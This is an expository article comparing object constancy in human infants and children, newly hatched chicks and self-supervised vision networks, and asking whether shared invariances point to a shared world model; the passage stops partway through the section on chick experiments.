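# Object constancy in infants, animals and learned vision models, and whether it points to a shared world model

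## What object constancy is and what a shared world model would mean

Object constancy is the ability to register an object's size, shape or identity as unchanged while its image changes with distance or viewpoint. Suppose a seated observer is looking at a cube with a round disc painted on its front face. If someone carries the cube across the room, its image in the observer's eye shrinks. If someone tips it backwards, the disc's image flattens into an ellipse. The observer still sees the same cube, unchanged in size, with a round disc on it. Psychologists have run experiments on this ability since the late 1880s, and computer scientists now test for something like it in neural networks that learn from images.

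Researchers call an object and its properties *distal*, and whatever reaches the eye or camera *proximal*. For example, the edge length of a 10 cm cube is distal, and the size of its image on the retina is proximal. A visual system receives only the proximal image, but a hand reaching for the cube has to open about 10 cm wherever the cube stands.

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen, in *Perceptual Constancy*, cites studies that found size constancy at short range in newborn babies and in goldfish. When different systems treat the same changes of image alike, that does not by itself show that each has a model of the same world inside it, because evolution or training may simply have rewarded similar responses.

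### The geometry of size and slant

An object of size S at distance D takes up a visual angle α at the eye, where tan α = S/D. For small angles in radians, tan α is close to α, so size is roughly distance times visual angle. The 10 cm cube at 1 m takes up 0.1 radian, or about 5.7 degrees. At 2 m it takes up half that, about 2.9 degrees.

Going from the angle back to the object is harder, because the angle fixes only the ratio of size to distance. Sperandio (2021), in *Developmental Trajectories of Size Constancy as Implicitly Examined by Simple Reaction Times*, used this ambiguity in an experiment with pictures of tennis balls, in which a 4 cm ball at 57 cm and an 8 cm ball at 114 cm both take up 4 degrees. Perception textbooks apply the same relation to experience and call it the size-distance invariance hypothesis. In the textbook chapter *Empiricist View*, the ratio of *perceived* size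 to *perceived* distance equals tan α, which leaves both values open until something else settles one of them. Distance cues can do this, such as the difference between the two eyes' images or the shift of the scene when the head moves. When those cues fail, people misjudge size as well as distance. The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz recalled that, as a child, he mistook people on the high balcony of a church steeple for dolls.

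Slant makes shape ambiguous in a similar way. A disc that faces the viewer projects a circle. If the disc is tilted away by an angle θ, the projection's width stays the same and its height is multiplied by the cosine of θ (ignoring the slight extra distortion when the disc is close). The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so a disc tilted by 60 degrees projects an ellipse half as high as it is wide. An ellipse of those proportions, seen face-on, projects the same outline. The image therefore limits the possible pairs of shape and slant, but it isn't enough to determine which pair is correct.

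### Scoring constancy

The standard experiment is size matching. In the version that Kavšek (2026), in *Development of size constancy in children*, uses as his example, a participant looks at a distant standard object and picks, from several nearby comparison objects, the one of the same size. The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a score for such choices. Let P be the size the participant picks, R the size that would match the standard's image, and C the standard's true size. The constancy ratio is

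(P − R) / (C − R).

With the 10 cm cube at 2 m and the comparison cubes at 1 m, a 5 cm comparison cube casts an image the same size as the standard's, so R = 5 and C = 10. A participant who picks the 9 cm cube scores (9 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.8. A score of 0 means the choice matched the size of the image, and 1 means it matched the size of the object. Scores above 1 also occur. Researchers call them overconstancy, and *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) points out that they are errors too.

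The ratio depends on which of the two objects the participant adjusts. Someone who accepts a near 9 cm cube as equal to a far 10 cm one should also accept a far cube of about 11.1 cm as equal to a near 10 cm one. The judgement is the same, but the score rises from 0.8 to about 0.89. The psychologist Robert Thouless replaced the three sizes with their logarithms, which gives 0.85 in both arrangements. Elner and Wright (2014), in *Phenomenal Regression to the Real Object in Physical and Virtual Worlds*, prefer his version for this reason. Anyone comparing scores across experiments has to check which formula produced them.

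Instructions strongly affect the constancy score. In a 1933 experiment by Holaday, ten people judged cubes on the floor of a large auditorium. By Brunswik's logarithmic recalculation, they averaged 0.86 when they judged in an everyday, practical way and 0.39 when they tried to match the image, as someone drawing in perspective would. When they imagined betting on the answer, they did better at both tasks, scoring 0.94 for the object and 0.25 for the image. They still did not fully match the image, so adults seem to find it hard to suppress constancy.

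Viewing conditions also affect constancy. With the normal scene in view, Holaday's participants scored 0.88 whether they used one eye or two. When they looked at dim squares in a darkroom with their heads on a chin rest, they scored 0.67 with two eyes and 0.15 with one. So one cue can substitute for another, and people can reach the same high score using different information.

Brunswik also pointed out that the classical laboratory test of length judgement places both lines at the same distance, so the longer line always casts the longer image. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the observer compared the lines' physical lengths or the lengths of their images. A test of constancy has to separate the two, whether the subject is a child, a fish or a network.

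### Property, individual and category

Writers on constancy often conflate three abilities that can occur separately. A child who picks the comparison cube of the right size has judged a *property*. A child who finds her own cube in a heap after someone has turned it over has recognised an *individual*, perhaps only by a scratch on one face. A child who calls the object a cube has recognised a *category*.

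Two cubes from the same factory share every visible property but are still two individuals. A candle remains the same candle as it burns down, though its size and shape change. Because the word "cube" fits a cube of any size, a system could discard size completely, get every category right and still fail the size-matching task. Much of the work on neural networks measures category recognition, so the difference between recognizing categories and tracking size matters when comparing a network's results with an infant's.

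Object permanence (registering that an object still exists while out of sight) and colour constancy (registering a surface's colour as unchanged under different light) are also separate abilities.

### What stays constant

Cohen argues that the common textbook definition of perceptual constancy, a stable response under changing conditions, cannot be right as it stands. If an observer's response were simply constant, she could not tell a telephone pole seen from 100 m from one seen from 1 m, or a penny seen at an angle from one seen head-on. Yet she easily can, and in the case of the pole the difference she perceives has something to do with size. On Cohen's account, she perceives some respects in which the two views are alike and others in which they differ, not just that they are roughly the same, and she can use either. That fits Holaday's results, where the same people's scores fell from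 0.86 to 0.39 when the instructions changed.

Researchers disagree about how far the projected shape remains part of experience. Morales, Bax and Firestone (2020), in *Sustained Representation of Perspectival Shape*, asked people to find a truly elliptical coin shown alongside a circular one. Henke and Weksler recount in a reply to the study that people searched more slowly when the circular coin was tilted so that its projection matched the ellipse. Morales and his colleagues concluded that a tilted coin keeps an elliptical appearance alongside its circular one. Burge and Burge (2022) reject that reading. They argue that awareness of perspective, of the kind Renaissance painters learned with effort, is related to perceiving shape but distinct from it. On either reading, the slower searches show that the projected shape still affects some stage of processing in people who know the coin is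 round.

Cohen concludes that nobody has a general account of which responses must stay fixed, under which changes, for something to count as constancy. So a claim of constancy should name both the property and the change, such as size under changes in distance or shape under rotation.

### Invariance and equivariance in learned models

The same point has a precise form in machine learning. A vision network's *encoder* turns an image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, often hundreds, that represents the image. Many encoders are trained by *self-supervised learning*, in which the training task comes from the images themselves and needs no human labels. In a widely used variant, which *DreamSAC* (2026) summarises, the training program makes two altered versions of an image, for instance by random cropping and colour shifts, and adjusts the encoder until their embeddings are similar.

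Researchers commonly measure that similarity by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To find out what an embedding contains, researchers freeze the encoder and train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, on its embeddings. If the probe can tell cups from chairs, the embeddings hold that information in an easily readable form, though the network itself may not use it.

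Ghaemi, Muller and Bakhtiari (2025), in *seq-JEPA*, give the standard definitions. Let f be the encoder, x an image and t a transformation of it, such as a rotation of the object shown. The encoder is *equivariant* to the transformation if some fixed change u_t of the embedding always corresponds to it:

f(t(x)) = u_t(f(x)).

The embedding f is *invariant* if u_t does nothing, so that f(t(x)) = f(x). An invariant embedding discards the viewpoint, while an equivariant one changes with it in a regular way, so that both the object and the direction of view can be recovered. *EquiCaps* (2025) describes a network designed to be equivariant. Each output unit gives the probability that an entity is present and a separate four-by-four matrix for the entity's pose.

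Object constancy in Cohen's sense looks more like equivariance with a stable component than invariance of the whole embedding. Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers, an object's size in tenths of a metre and its distance in metres. The 10 cm cube gives (1, 1) at 1 m and (1, 2) at 2 m. The first number stays constant, and a linear probe can read it off, but the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is only about 0.95. A 20 cm cube at 2 m gives (2, 2), whose cosine similarity with (1, 1) is 1. The wrong cube is therefore the closer match by cosine similarity, even though the encoder represents size correctly. This makes low similarity between two views poor evidence that a network lacks constancy.

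Some kinds of invariance can work against object constancy. Cropping an image and enlarging the crop makes the object appear larger, so an encoder trained to ignore this change learns to ignore image size. It would then tend to treat a 10 cm cube and a 20 cm cube at the same distance as alike, which is close to the opposite of size constancy. This invariance is useful for some engineering purposes. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025) gives the example of obstacle representations that do not vary with the obstacle's size or brightness.

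Ghaemi and colleagues tested how well several networks' embeddings capture both an object's category and its rotation, using computer renderings of objects that vary in rotation, lighting and floor colour. They used a linear probe on the embeddings to classify the object and a second readout to predict the rotation between two views. The rotation predictions were scored by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. BYOL and SimCLR train networks to produce similar embeddings for altered views, while ContextSSL trains explicitly for equivariance. Ghaemi's own method, seq-JEPA, takes several views of an object and the rotations between them (the "actions") and learns to predict the embedding of the next view.

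| Training method | Category accuracy | Rotation, R² |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 82.90% | 0.12 |
| SimCLR | 81.13% | 0.35 |
| ContextSSL | 80.40% | 0.74 |
| seq-JEPA | 87.41% | 0.71 |
| seq-JEPA without actions | 86.05% | 0.29 |

BYOL and ContextSSL differ by 2.5 points in object classification accuracy and by a factor of six in how well rotation can be predicted from their embeddings. The top accuracy for seq-JEPA comes partly from combining five views at test time; with a single view it reached 84.08%. Classification accuracy is also only an indirect measure of invariance, since a probe can identify an object's category from an embedding that changes whenever the object rotates. Because the renderings do not systematically vary distance, these results provide no evidence about size constancy.

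### What two systems might share

A system's world model is an internal representation of the objects and regularities behind its input, which it can use to predict or plan. The claim that two systems share a world model has three versions, which differ in strength.

In the weakest version, the two systems share only **behaviour**, giving the same answers when distance or viewpoint changes. This version is the easiest to test, but systems that work very differently inside could meet it. In one demonstration that *Empiricist View* describes, viewers in a dark room saw an enlarged photograph of a playing card, placed so that it took up the same visual angle as a normal card closer to them. They reported a normal card at the closer distance because they relied on their memory of how big cards are. Cohen describes a subtler possibility, drawn from models of colour constancy. A system could compare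 two signals and check whether a change of lighting alone would explain the difference, without working out the surface's own colour. He thinks the same idea may apply to other constancies. For the cube, the system would check whether a change of distance could turn one image into the other. It would need to estimate the distances, but it could answer correctly without ever representing "10 cm".

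A stronger version is about **relations among representations**. Two systems may use different numbers internally and still place the same things close together or far apart, so that the cube is nearer to a brick than to a ball in both. Researchers call the degree of this similarity representational alignment. It goes beyond matching answers, but it could come from proximal features, such as similar outlines, and neither system has to use the arrangement for anything.

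In the strongest version, both systems share **usable variables**, meaning that each has internal variables that function as size, distance or "this particular object", and uses them to predict what comes next. A system with such variables for the cube can work out that moving from 1 m to 2 m away will shrink the cube's image from 5.7 to 2.9 degrees. If an experimenter changed the internal value for size and left distance alone, the predicted image should change accordingly. Finding size in an embedding with a probe does not show that the system uses it to predict in this way. Seq-JEPA does predict across changes of view, and Ghaemi and colleagues call it a world model for that reason, but its success does not show whether another network or an animal predicts with the same variables.

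### The rival explanation

Two systems may also have the same invariance because they had similar training signals. A training signal is what a learner is rewarded or corrected for, together with the data it learns from. If two learners both receive successive views of turning objects, and both benefit from treating those views as one object, both will learn to tolerate rotation, even if they have nothing else in common.

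The two explanations predict different results when the training signal changes. If the invariance comes from a model of the objects themselves, learners with quite different signals should arrive at much the same invariances, provided their data still carry enough information about the objects. They should also extend those invariances to objects and changes that training never covered. If the invariance comes from the signal, learners should acquire whatever invariances the signal encourages, including wrong ones. For example, a learner that regularly sees a cube replaced by a ball, and learns to treat views close together in time as views of one thing, should end up with similar embeddings for the cube and the ball, even though they are different objects.

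The last row of the table is a small experiment of this kind. When Ghaemi and colleagues withheld the actions, the accuracy with which rotation could be read from the network fell from 0.71 to 0.29, while category accuracy barely changed. The training-signal account predicts this drop for rotation. The drop is only weak evidence against a world model, though, because withholding the actions also removed information that would help any learner build one. The stable category accuracy does not favour a world model either, since the network still trained on sequences of views of single objects.

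The two accounts can both be true. Because data come from the world, a signal that rewards good prediction may also reward an accurate model of the world. Some theorists argue that sufficiently capable models converge on one model of reality for roughly this reason. Only similarity beyond what the shared signal would produce by itself needs explaining. For a newborn baby, that signal must include natural selection, which experimenters cannot rerun. They can retrain networks much more easily, and they can control what a young animal sees from its first day.

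## Experiments with infants and children

Babies cannot follow instructions or pick out a matching cube, so researchers study their constancy mainly by timing how long they look at things. From about age two, children can do matching tasks like the ones above. The two kinds of experiment seem to disagree, since babies show size constancy in looking studies in their first week of life, but four-year-olds make large errors in matching studies.

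### What a longer look shows

The usual method with infants is *habituation*, which relies on infants looking for less and less time at something they have seen repeatedly. *Development of Visual Size Constancy During the 1st Year of Human Infancy* (McKenzie, Tootell and Day, 1980) used a typical version. An infant sat facing a grey screen, and an experimenter swung a model of a woman's head up above it and left it there until the infant had looked away for a full second. The experimenter then took the head down and raised it again when the infant was facing forward. Once the infant's looks had fallen below half their initial length on two trials in a row, the experimenter changed the head's size, its distance, both or neither, and measured whether looking time went up again.

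A rise after a change is evidence that the infant remembers the old stimulus and can tell the new one from it. Streri, de Hevia and colleagues (2013), in *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?*, go further and argue that habituation shows that infants have mental representations, because it requires memory and comparison. That is fair if "representation" means any stored trace of what the infant saw. The rise alone doesn't show whether the trace describes an object or an image, so that conclusion depends on what the experimenter changed and what stayed the same.

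A result is harder to interpret when looking time does not rise, because an infant may notice a change and find it uninteresting. Infants also do not always prefer what is new. In one study that Streri and colleagues describe, newborns watched a video of a talking face for 90 seconds and then looked longer at a photograph of that face than at a stranger's.

Gordon Bronson suggested in 1974 that newborn habituation might not involve memory. If a baby stares at one spot, the cells in that part of the retina adapt, and a new picture may attract attention only because it stimulates fresh cells. Alan Slater and his colleagues tested this by covering one of the baby's eyes during habituation and the other during the test. Slater (2002) reports in *Visual perception in the newborn infant* that the babies still preferred the new picture, although the eye they were now using had not adapted to the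 old one.

### Size within arm's reach

The first experimenters to study size constancy in infants, in the 1940s and 1950s, recorded which objects babies reached for. Their results were ambiguous, since a baby might ignore a distant object because it is out of reach, whatever size it seems. T. G. R. Bower used conditioning instead, in experiments he described in *The Visual World of Infants* (Scientific American, 1966). He trained babies to turn their heads for a reward, an adult popping up to play peekaboo, and studied which other objects drew the same response. He concluded that size constancy is present in the first few months. In 1972, McKenzie and Day measured looking time in infants aged 6 to 20 weeks and found no sign of size constancy.

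The 1980 experiments were meant to settle the matter. In the first, 32 infants with an average age of six months were divided into four groups of eight. The groups habituated to different things, but at test they all saw a life-size head at 60 cm. The recovery scores below give the rise in looking time on a logarithmic scale.

| Habituated to | What changed at test | Recovery, 6 months | Recovery, 4 months |
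|---|---|---|---|
| Life-size head at 60 cm | Nothing | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Life-size head at 30 cm | Distance and image size | 0.16 | 1.09 |
| Half-size head at 60 cm | Object size and image size | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| Half-size head at 30 cm | Object size and distance | 0.96 | 1.15 |

The last group looked much longer at the test head, although its image was as large as before and should have seemed familiar if six-month-olds went by image size. Taken together, the two groups for whom the object's size had changed recovered significantly more than the two for whom it had not. The individual scores are noisy, though. Infants who saw no change recovered more than infants who saw the head move, which is hard to explain except as chance variation in groups of eight.

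Another 32 infants, aged about four months, showed no reliable difference between the groups. When McKenzie and colleagues analysed only the 16 who looked most steadily, the results somewhat resembled the older infants' pattern, but one of the four groups then had only one infant. In further experiments, they found constancy at eight months for distances up to 70 cm, but none at six months when the object was 100 or 200 cm away.

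Ten years later Slater, Mattock and Brown reported size constancy in newborns, by which Slater means babies in their first seven days. They familiarised each baby with either a small or a large cube, showing it at different distances from trial to trial. Then they presented both cubes together, the small one at 30.5 cm and the large one at 61 cm, so that their images on the retina were the same size. The babies looked more at the cube they had not seen before, whether it was the small or the large one, so a general preference for nearer or larger objects can't explain the result.

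Differences in familiarisation are a more likely explanation for the conflicting results than newborns having an ability that four-month-olds lack. McKenzie's infants saw the head at only one distance before the test, so any change of distance was new to them. Slater's babies had already seen their cube at several distances, so its size was the main thing that could be new.

The newborn experiment matched the image sizes of the two objects, so it shows that babies can respond to physical size, but not whether they favour physical size or image size when the two conflict. Carl Granrud tested this with four-month-olds in 2006. In one condition, which Kavšek describes, infants habituated to an object 10 cm across at a distance of 50 cm. They then saw two objects together at 30 cm. One was the same 10 cm object, whose image had grown from 11.3 to 18.4 degrees. The other was 6 cm across, but its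 image was 11.3 degrees, the same size as the image during habituation. The infants looked longer at the 6 cm object, so the change in physical size mattered more to them than the change in image size.

Passing this test doesn't require complete constancy. Suppose an infant perceived the object at 50 cm as 8.5 cm across and judged the two objects at 30 cm correctly. The remembered size would still be closer to 10 cm than to 6 cm, so the infant would pass. On these assumptions, any remembered size above 8 cm is enough, and 8 cm corresponds to a constancy ratio of only 0.5. Looking studies therefore can't measure how accurate infants' size constancy is.

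### Shape at a slant and in the round

Slater and Victoria Morison reported in 1985 that newborns recognise a flat shape when its slant changes. A baby who relied on the projected outline alone would treat the tilted shape as new. Slater concludes that shape and size constancy are present at birth.

Recognising a solid object from a new side is harder, because the new view may contain surfaces and edges that the old ones did not. Kellman and Arterberry (2006) review a series of experiments on this in *Infant Visual Perception*. In the first, from 1984, Philip Kellman habituated 16-week-old infants to videos of an object turning about two different axes in alternation. He then showed them the same object and a different one, each turning about a third axis. Although all the views were new, the infants treated the original object as familiar and looked longer at the different one.

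Other infants saw still pictures taken from the same rotations, either 6 or 24 of them, for one or two seconds each. They showed no sign of recognising the object afterwards. The infants seem to have needed to see one view change continuously into the next. Kellman and Short (1987) found that it made no difference whether the object or the infant moved. They also found that infants recognised the object when only its changing contours were visible. Adults who saw still views of those objects could not work out their solid form or match the views by resemblance, so the infants are unlikely to have succeeded by comparing pictures.

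Older infants also have trouble with still views. Kellman and Arterberry report consistent failures up to nine months, except that infants can recognise an object in a still view if they first learned its form from motion. They take this as evidence against the empiricist idea that people build an object's solid form from stored still views, and suspect that evolution produced a mechanism specifically for perceiving form from motion.

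The still-picture result is also relevant to the training-signal explanation. Those infants saw up to 24 views of one object in quick succession. A learner could link such views by their closeness in time, but a single session was not enough for the infants to do so. The experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that months of watching things turn had taught them how to use continuous motion.

### From one object to others like it

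Ayzenberg, Lourenco and Peelen (2022), in *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model*, asked which *different* objects infants treat as alike, whereas the experiments described so far tested whether infants recognise the same object again. They compared the infants' results with those of several computer models. They were testing the idea of a shape skeleton, a set of axes running through the middle of an object's parts. A stick figure is roughly a person's shape skeleton, which changes little if the person puts on a thick coat.

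The study tested 82 infants aged 6 to 12 months in two experiments. Each infant habituated to a video of a single unfamiliar object rotating. The test objects all had parts shaped differently from those of the first object, but some had the same skeleton and some did not. In the first experiment, 25 of 34 infants looked longer at the object with the new skeleton. In the second, the objects also shared a rough layout, with two parts on either side of a third, so this layout could not distinguish them. Of the 48 infants in that experiment, 33 looked longer at the object with the new skeleton.

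The infants noticed the change in the parts, since they looked longer at an object with the old skeleton and new parts on the first test trial. Ayzenberg and colleagues also argue that the two kinds of test object were equally easy to tell from the original, because first-trial looking times did not differ significantly. The times were close in the first experiment, at 8.3 and 9.2 seconds, but they were 6.9 and 10.8 seconds in the second, which is weak support for that claim.

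For the comparison, the researchers fed each model's output for the habituation video into an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input. The autoencoder's error falls as the input becomes familiar and rises when the input changes, so they could apply the infants' habituation criterion to this error. Four of the models were neural networks for object recognition, including one trained on video from cameras worn by infants. The others computed the skeleton, the similarity of pixels or the motion in the image.

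The skeletal model came closest to the infants in both experiments. Both the model and the infants did significantly better than the four recognition networks and the pixel model. In the second experiment, none of the recognition networks performed above chance. The motion model's scores did not differ significantly from the infants', which fits the findings on rotating objects.

The skeletal model's high score is unsurprising, because the researchers had defined "same" and "different" by the skeleton when they made the objects. The infants' behaviour is more informative, because they generalised by skeleton after seeing one object, without being told to ignore the parts. At this age infants see only about ten objects regularly and understand about seven words, so they can hardly have learned this from naming many things. The recognition networks' failure shows that extensive training on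 images doesn't automatically produce the same generalisation. It is weaker evidence about object constancy itself, because the test objects really did differ in shape.

### Children's errors at a distance

Kavšek collected 24 size-matching studies with 6,817 judgements, the earliest from 1926. He converted the results into percentage errors. An error of −20 means that a child judged a 10 cm object to be 8 cm. The averages for the full data set are:

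| Age | Under 3 m | 3–5 m | 6–10 m | Over 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | −11.1 | −19.5 | −40.1 | −52.4 |
| 5–6 | −2.1 | −9.5 | −15.6 | −23.4 |
| 7–8 | −2.4 | −4.7 | −10.1 | −12.9 |
| 9–10 | −3.9 | −1.8 | −8.1 | −9.1 |
| 11–13 | no data | −0.9 | −4.3 | −8.5 |
| Adults | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.8 | +0.1 |

Young children underestimate the size of distant objects, and the error shrinks with age. From the age of five, their judgements are nearly correct for objects less than 3 m away. The averages combine studies with different procedures, and data for distances under 3 m are sparse, so small differences between averages mean little.

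Even the largest errors are much smaller than they would be if children judged size by the retinal image alone. In Franz Beyrl's 1926 study, the youngest children, those under five, underestimated an object at 11 m by 40 per cent compared with one at 1 m. A child who matched the retinal images would have underestimated it by 91 per cent. The youngest group's constancy ratio was therefore about 0.56, which is poor but well above zero.

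Some of the error comes from the task. For distances beyond 5 m, with the distant object and the comparison visible at a glance, the average error across all ages was 18.6 per cent when experimenters showed the comparison objects one at a time, but only 5.4 per cent when they showed the whole series together. Perception of the distant object presumably didn't change that much between procedures. Language may also contribute, since Sperandio points out that young children can misunderstand questions about which thing "is" or "looks" bigger. She avoided this problem by measuring reaction times to her pictures of tennis balls, because people press a button sooner for things they perceive as larger. Her 130 participants, from five-year-olds to adults, responded faster to the larger, farther ball despite the matched images. But that ball was little more than a metre away, so she did not test the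 distances at which children make their large errors.

Psychologists have proposed three explanations for those errors. One, from Shallo and Rock, is that children can judge true size but are distracted by image size. When Shallo and Rock gave children comparison objects that all had the same image size, so that the children couldn't match by image size, their judgments became almost accurate at 61 m. But Granrud and Schmechel repeated the experiment and found the usual underestimation.

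Leibowitz and colleagues blamed children's immature use of distance cues that work with one eye, such as perspective and texture. They found that covering one eye made children, but not adults, do worse at long range. Kavšek and Granrud found no such effect at 61 m at any age.

Granrud's explanation is that older children learn to correct for distance deliberately. They know that faraway things look small, so they choose a larger match. In 2009 he tested children aged 5 to 10 with objects at 6.1 and 61 m, and those who understood how distance affects apparent size did better at 61 m. His explanation is best supported for long distances, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the biggest improvement in Kavšek's table comes at about five, when few children use the strategy, and it appears at short range too, where the strategy is hardly needed. Kavšek suggests that the early gains come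 from better use of depth cues and that deliberate correction adds to them later.

### Why the two kinds of study seem to disagree

Differences in distance and test difficulty account for most of the disagreement. Infant studies use objects less than about 2 m away, while matching studies mostly use objects farther away. At distances under 3 m, where the two kinds of study are most comparable, five-year-olds' matches are off by only about 2 per cent.

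The infant tests are also much easier to pass. Slater's cubes differed by a factor of two and Granrud's objects by 40 per cent. An infant only has to treat the right one as more familiar. An infant with a constancy ratio of 0.56, like that of Beyrl's youngest children at 11 m, would pass Granrud's test. The same degree of constancy can therefore count as success in a looking study and as a 40 per cent error in a matching study.

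There is also a real change with age, which the available distance cues help to explain. When people look at something close, their eyes turn inwards (*vergence*) and the lenses adjust focus (*accommodation*). Both cues are reliable up to about 2 m, and many researchers assume that young infants rely on them. Farther away, people depend more on pictorial cues such as perspective and texture. Infants begin to use these between the fifth and seventh months, according to Kellman and Arterberry, and Kavšek cites several studies in which children keep improving for years. That would explain why six-month-olds succeeded at 60 cm and failed at 1 m, although they may also have been less interested in the farther object.

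### Doubts about the newborn result

A baby could pass Slater's test without working out how far away anything is. Wilkinson and Metta (2014), in *Bilateral gain control; an “innate predisposition” for all sorts of things*, simulated a simple agent with two eyes that point straight ahead. The agent attends only when corresponding points in both eyes receive a signal. Because the lines of sight are parallel, they are as far apart at 10 m as at 10 cm. Two marks with the same spacing as the eyes will therefore draw the agent's attention at any distance. Marks twice as far apart won't, even when they are twice as far away and cast the same image in each eye alone. The agent found the "same size" object at every distance tested and ignored the double-sized one, though it calculated neither distance nor visual angle.

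This shows that behaviour resembling size constancy can come from a very simple mechanism, but it doesn't reproduce what the newborns did. The agent has a fixed preference for one size, and Wilkinson and Metta acknowledge that it could not tell a double-sized object from a triple-sized one. The newborns learned either of two sizes and then preferred the other. To do the same, the mechanism would need some memory for patterns across the two eyes, which the simulation lacks. If the proposal is right, newborns should lose size constancy when one eye is covered. This can be tested, because Slater's eye-patch experiments show that newborns can habituate with one eye.

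Another doubt is whether vergence, the angle between the eyes, affects perceived size at all. In *Does Vergence Affect Perceived Size?*, Linton (2021) had 11 adults watch a target in darkness while their vergence changed as if the target were approaching from 50 to 25 cm. If vergence produced full size constancy, a target whose retinal image stayed the same size would have seemed to shrink by half. Linton found no evidence of any effect on perceived size, and suggests that people judge visual scale by cognitive means. If he is right about adults, newborns seem less likely to use vergence to correct for distance, and it is hard to see what cognitive means a two-day-old could use instead.

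The babies might then have responded to changes in the image caused by their own head movements. If a baby's head moves 1 cm sideways, a cube at 30.5 cm shifts by about 1.9 degrees against a distant background, and a cube at 61 cm by half as much. The two test images were therefore the same size but shifted by different amounts. The familiar cube had appeared at several distances, however, so its image had no single amount of shift. For a given head movement, the ratio of image size to shift stayed the same across those distances, because it depends on the cube's physical size. A baby who used this ratio would have a form of size constancy, though perhaps without any separate representation of distance.

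People who regain their sight through surgery late in life misjudge distances, which suggests that seeing depth takes practice. But their visual systems have spent years without normal input and may have deteriorated or taken on other functions. Their difficulties show that normal vision needs experience to develop or to persist, and are only weak evidence of what a healthy infant can do in its first week.

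### What is present at birth and what develops

The only constancies with good evidence in newborns are size constancy at distances up to about 60 cm and shape constancy for flat shapes as their slant changes. The evidence comes from a few experiments, mostly by Slater's group, although Granrud also reported size constancy in newborns. These experiments are much better evidence that the abilities exist than of how they work.

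Kellman and Arterberry report that the youngest infants found to perceive solid form were eight weeks old and saw it in displays of moving dots. From 16 weeks, there is evidence that infants can recognise an object when it rotates about a new axis, but only if they see continuous motion. Accurate judgement of size at long range develops throughout childhood.

Newborns who have constancy still lack other abilities that a model of objects would normally include. Slater and his colleagues showed newborns a rod moving behind a block, with only its two ends visible. Afterwards, the babies looked longer at a complete rod than at a broken one, apparently because they had seen the two ends as separate things. Two-month-olds can see a single rod if the block is narrow enough. Kellman and Arterberry attribute the change to maturing motion perception, because infants begin to distinguish directions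 of motion at about the same age. Constancy at birth is therefore weak evidence for a general world model, since it could be one of several separate abilities that appear at different times.

The newborn results rule out learning constancy by comparing sight with touch or by moving around objects, because babies of that age can't reach for things or crawl. But they have been looking at faces, hands and blankets for hours or days before testing, and experimenters can't ethically control that. With newly hatched chicks, experimenters can choose what the animal sees from the start, even limiting it to a single object.

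## Experiments with animals

A chick can walk on the day it hatches and needs no parent to feed it, so an experimenter can raise it in isolation. A young monkey, rat or pigeon needs a parent, so it grows up seeing an object that turns, approaches and moves away.

### One object for a week

Wood (2013), in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations at the onset of visual object experience*, tested whether chicks could recognise the first object they ever saw from sides they had not seen. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. The 35 chicks hatched in darkness, and each then lived alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, a single virtual object appeared on one screen, switching to the other every two hours. It rocked back and forth through only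 60 degrees, taking six seconds each time. Each chick saw one of two objects from one of two sides, which made four groups.

The experiment needed no instructions or rewards because newly hatched chicks *imprint* on a conspicuous object they see early, which means they become attached to it and try to stay near it. In the second week, each chick completed 168 trials. For 20 minutes of every hour, one screen showed the chick's own object and the other showed an unfamiliar one. The chick's object turned through one of 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new. Wood counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object than near the other.

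*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks were correct on 79 per cent of trials with the familiar range of views and 69 per cent with new ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The 79 per cent is a useful benchmark because even a chick that recognises its object perfectly will sometimes wander away from it. The chicks kept about two-thirds of their advantage over chance (19 of 29 percentage points) when the view was new.

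This test is hard because turning an object hides some surfaces and exposes others, so a new view of the chick's own object could differ more from what it had seen in the first week than the unfamiliar object did. Wood measured these differences pixel by pixel. The chicks recognised their object even in those cases, when going to the more similar image would have led them to the wrong screen.

In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, Wood and Wood (2015) made image matching even less useful. Ten chicks spent their first week with only three still images of an object, taken 15 degrees apart and switching abruptly once a second. At test, this familiar object appeared in 27 viewpoint ranges, turned by up to 60 degrees sideways and up or down. The unfamiliar object always faced the way the familiar one had faced in the first week, so it looked as familiar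 as possible.

The researchers also calculated which object an image-matching animal would choose in each of 54 cases (27 ranges for each of two possible imprinted objects). A model that compared pixels chose correctly in 11 cases. A model of V1, the first visual area of the mammalian cortex, compared edges at various scales and orientations and chose correctly in 15. The chicks, on average, chose correctly in 35. They stayed with their own object when it appeared in its familiar view, which rules out the possibility that they were going to whatever looked newest. That strategy could also have scored well, because the image-matching models did worse than chance.

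The chicks varied a lot. As a group, they were correct on only 59 per cent of trials. Six of the ten did better than chance, or five when the familiar range of viewpoints is excluded. Yet all ten spent most of the rest periods beside their object, which shows they had imprinted, so a chick can evidently be attached to an object without recognising it from a new side.

It's less clear what the successful chicks had learned. They did no worse when the object was turned further from its original position, but they did better when more of it was visible. Wood and Wood mention that adult rats trained to tell the same two objects apart relied on features smaller than the whole object. A chick might likewise look for one distinctive part that is visible from many sides, and so recognise the object without representing its solid shape.

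In another experiment, Wood found that chicks retain information about the view as well as the object's identity, so their representations are not simply invariant to view. Chicks that were more sensitive to identity were less sensitive to the view, which suggests that their representations don't keep the two kinds of information fully separate.

### Objects that move too fast or not smoothly

If chicks learn by treating views seen close together in time as views of one object, the way an object moves should affect how well they learn to recognise it. In 2016 Wood's group raised some chicks with a slowly turning object and others with one that turned faster. Chicks raised with the slow object recognised it from new viewpoints and at new speeds. Those raised with a faster object did not, and the faster it had turned, the worse they were at recognising it when the viewpoint changed.

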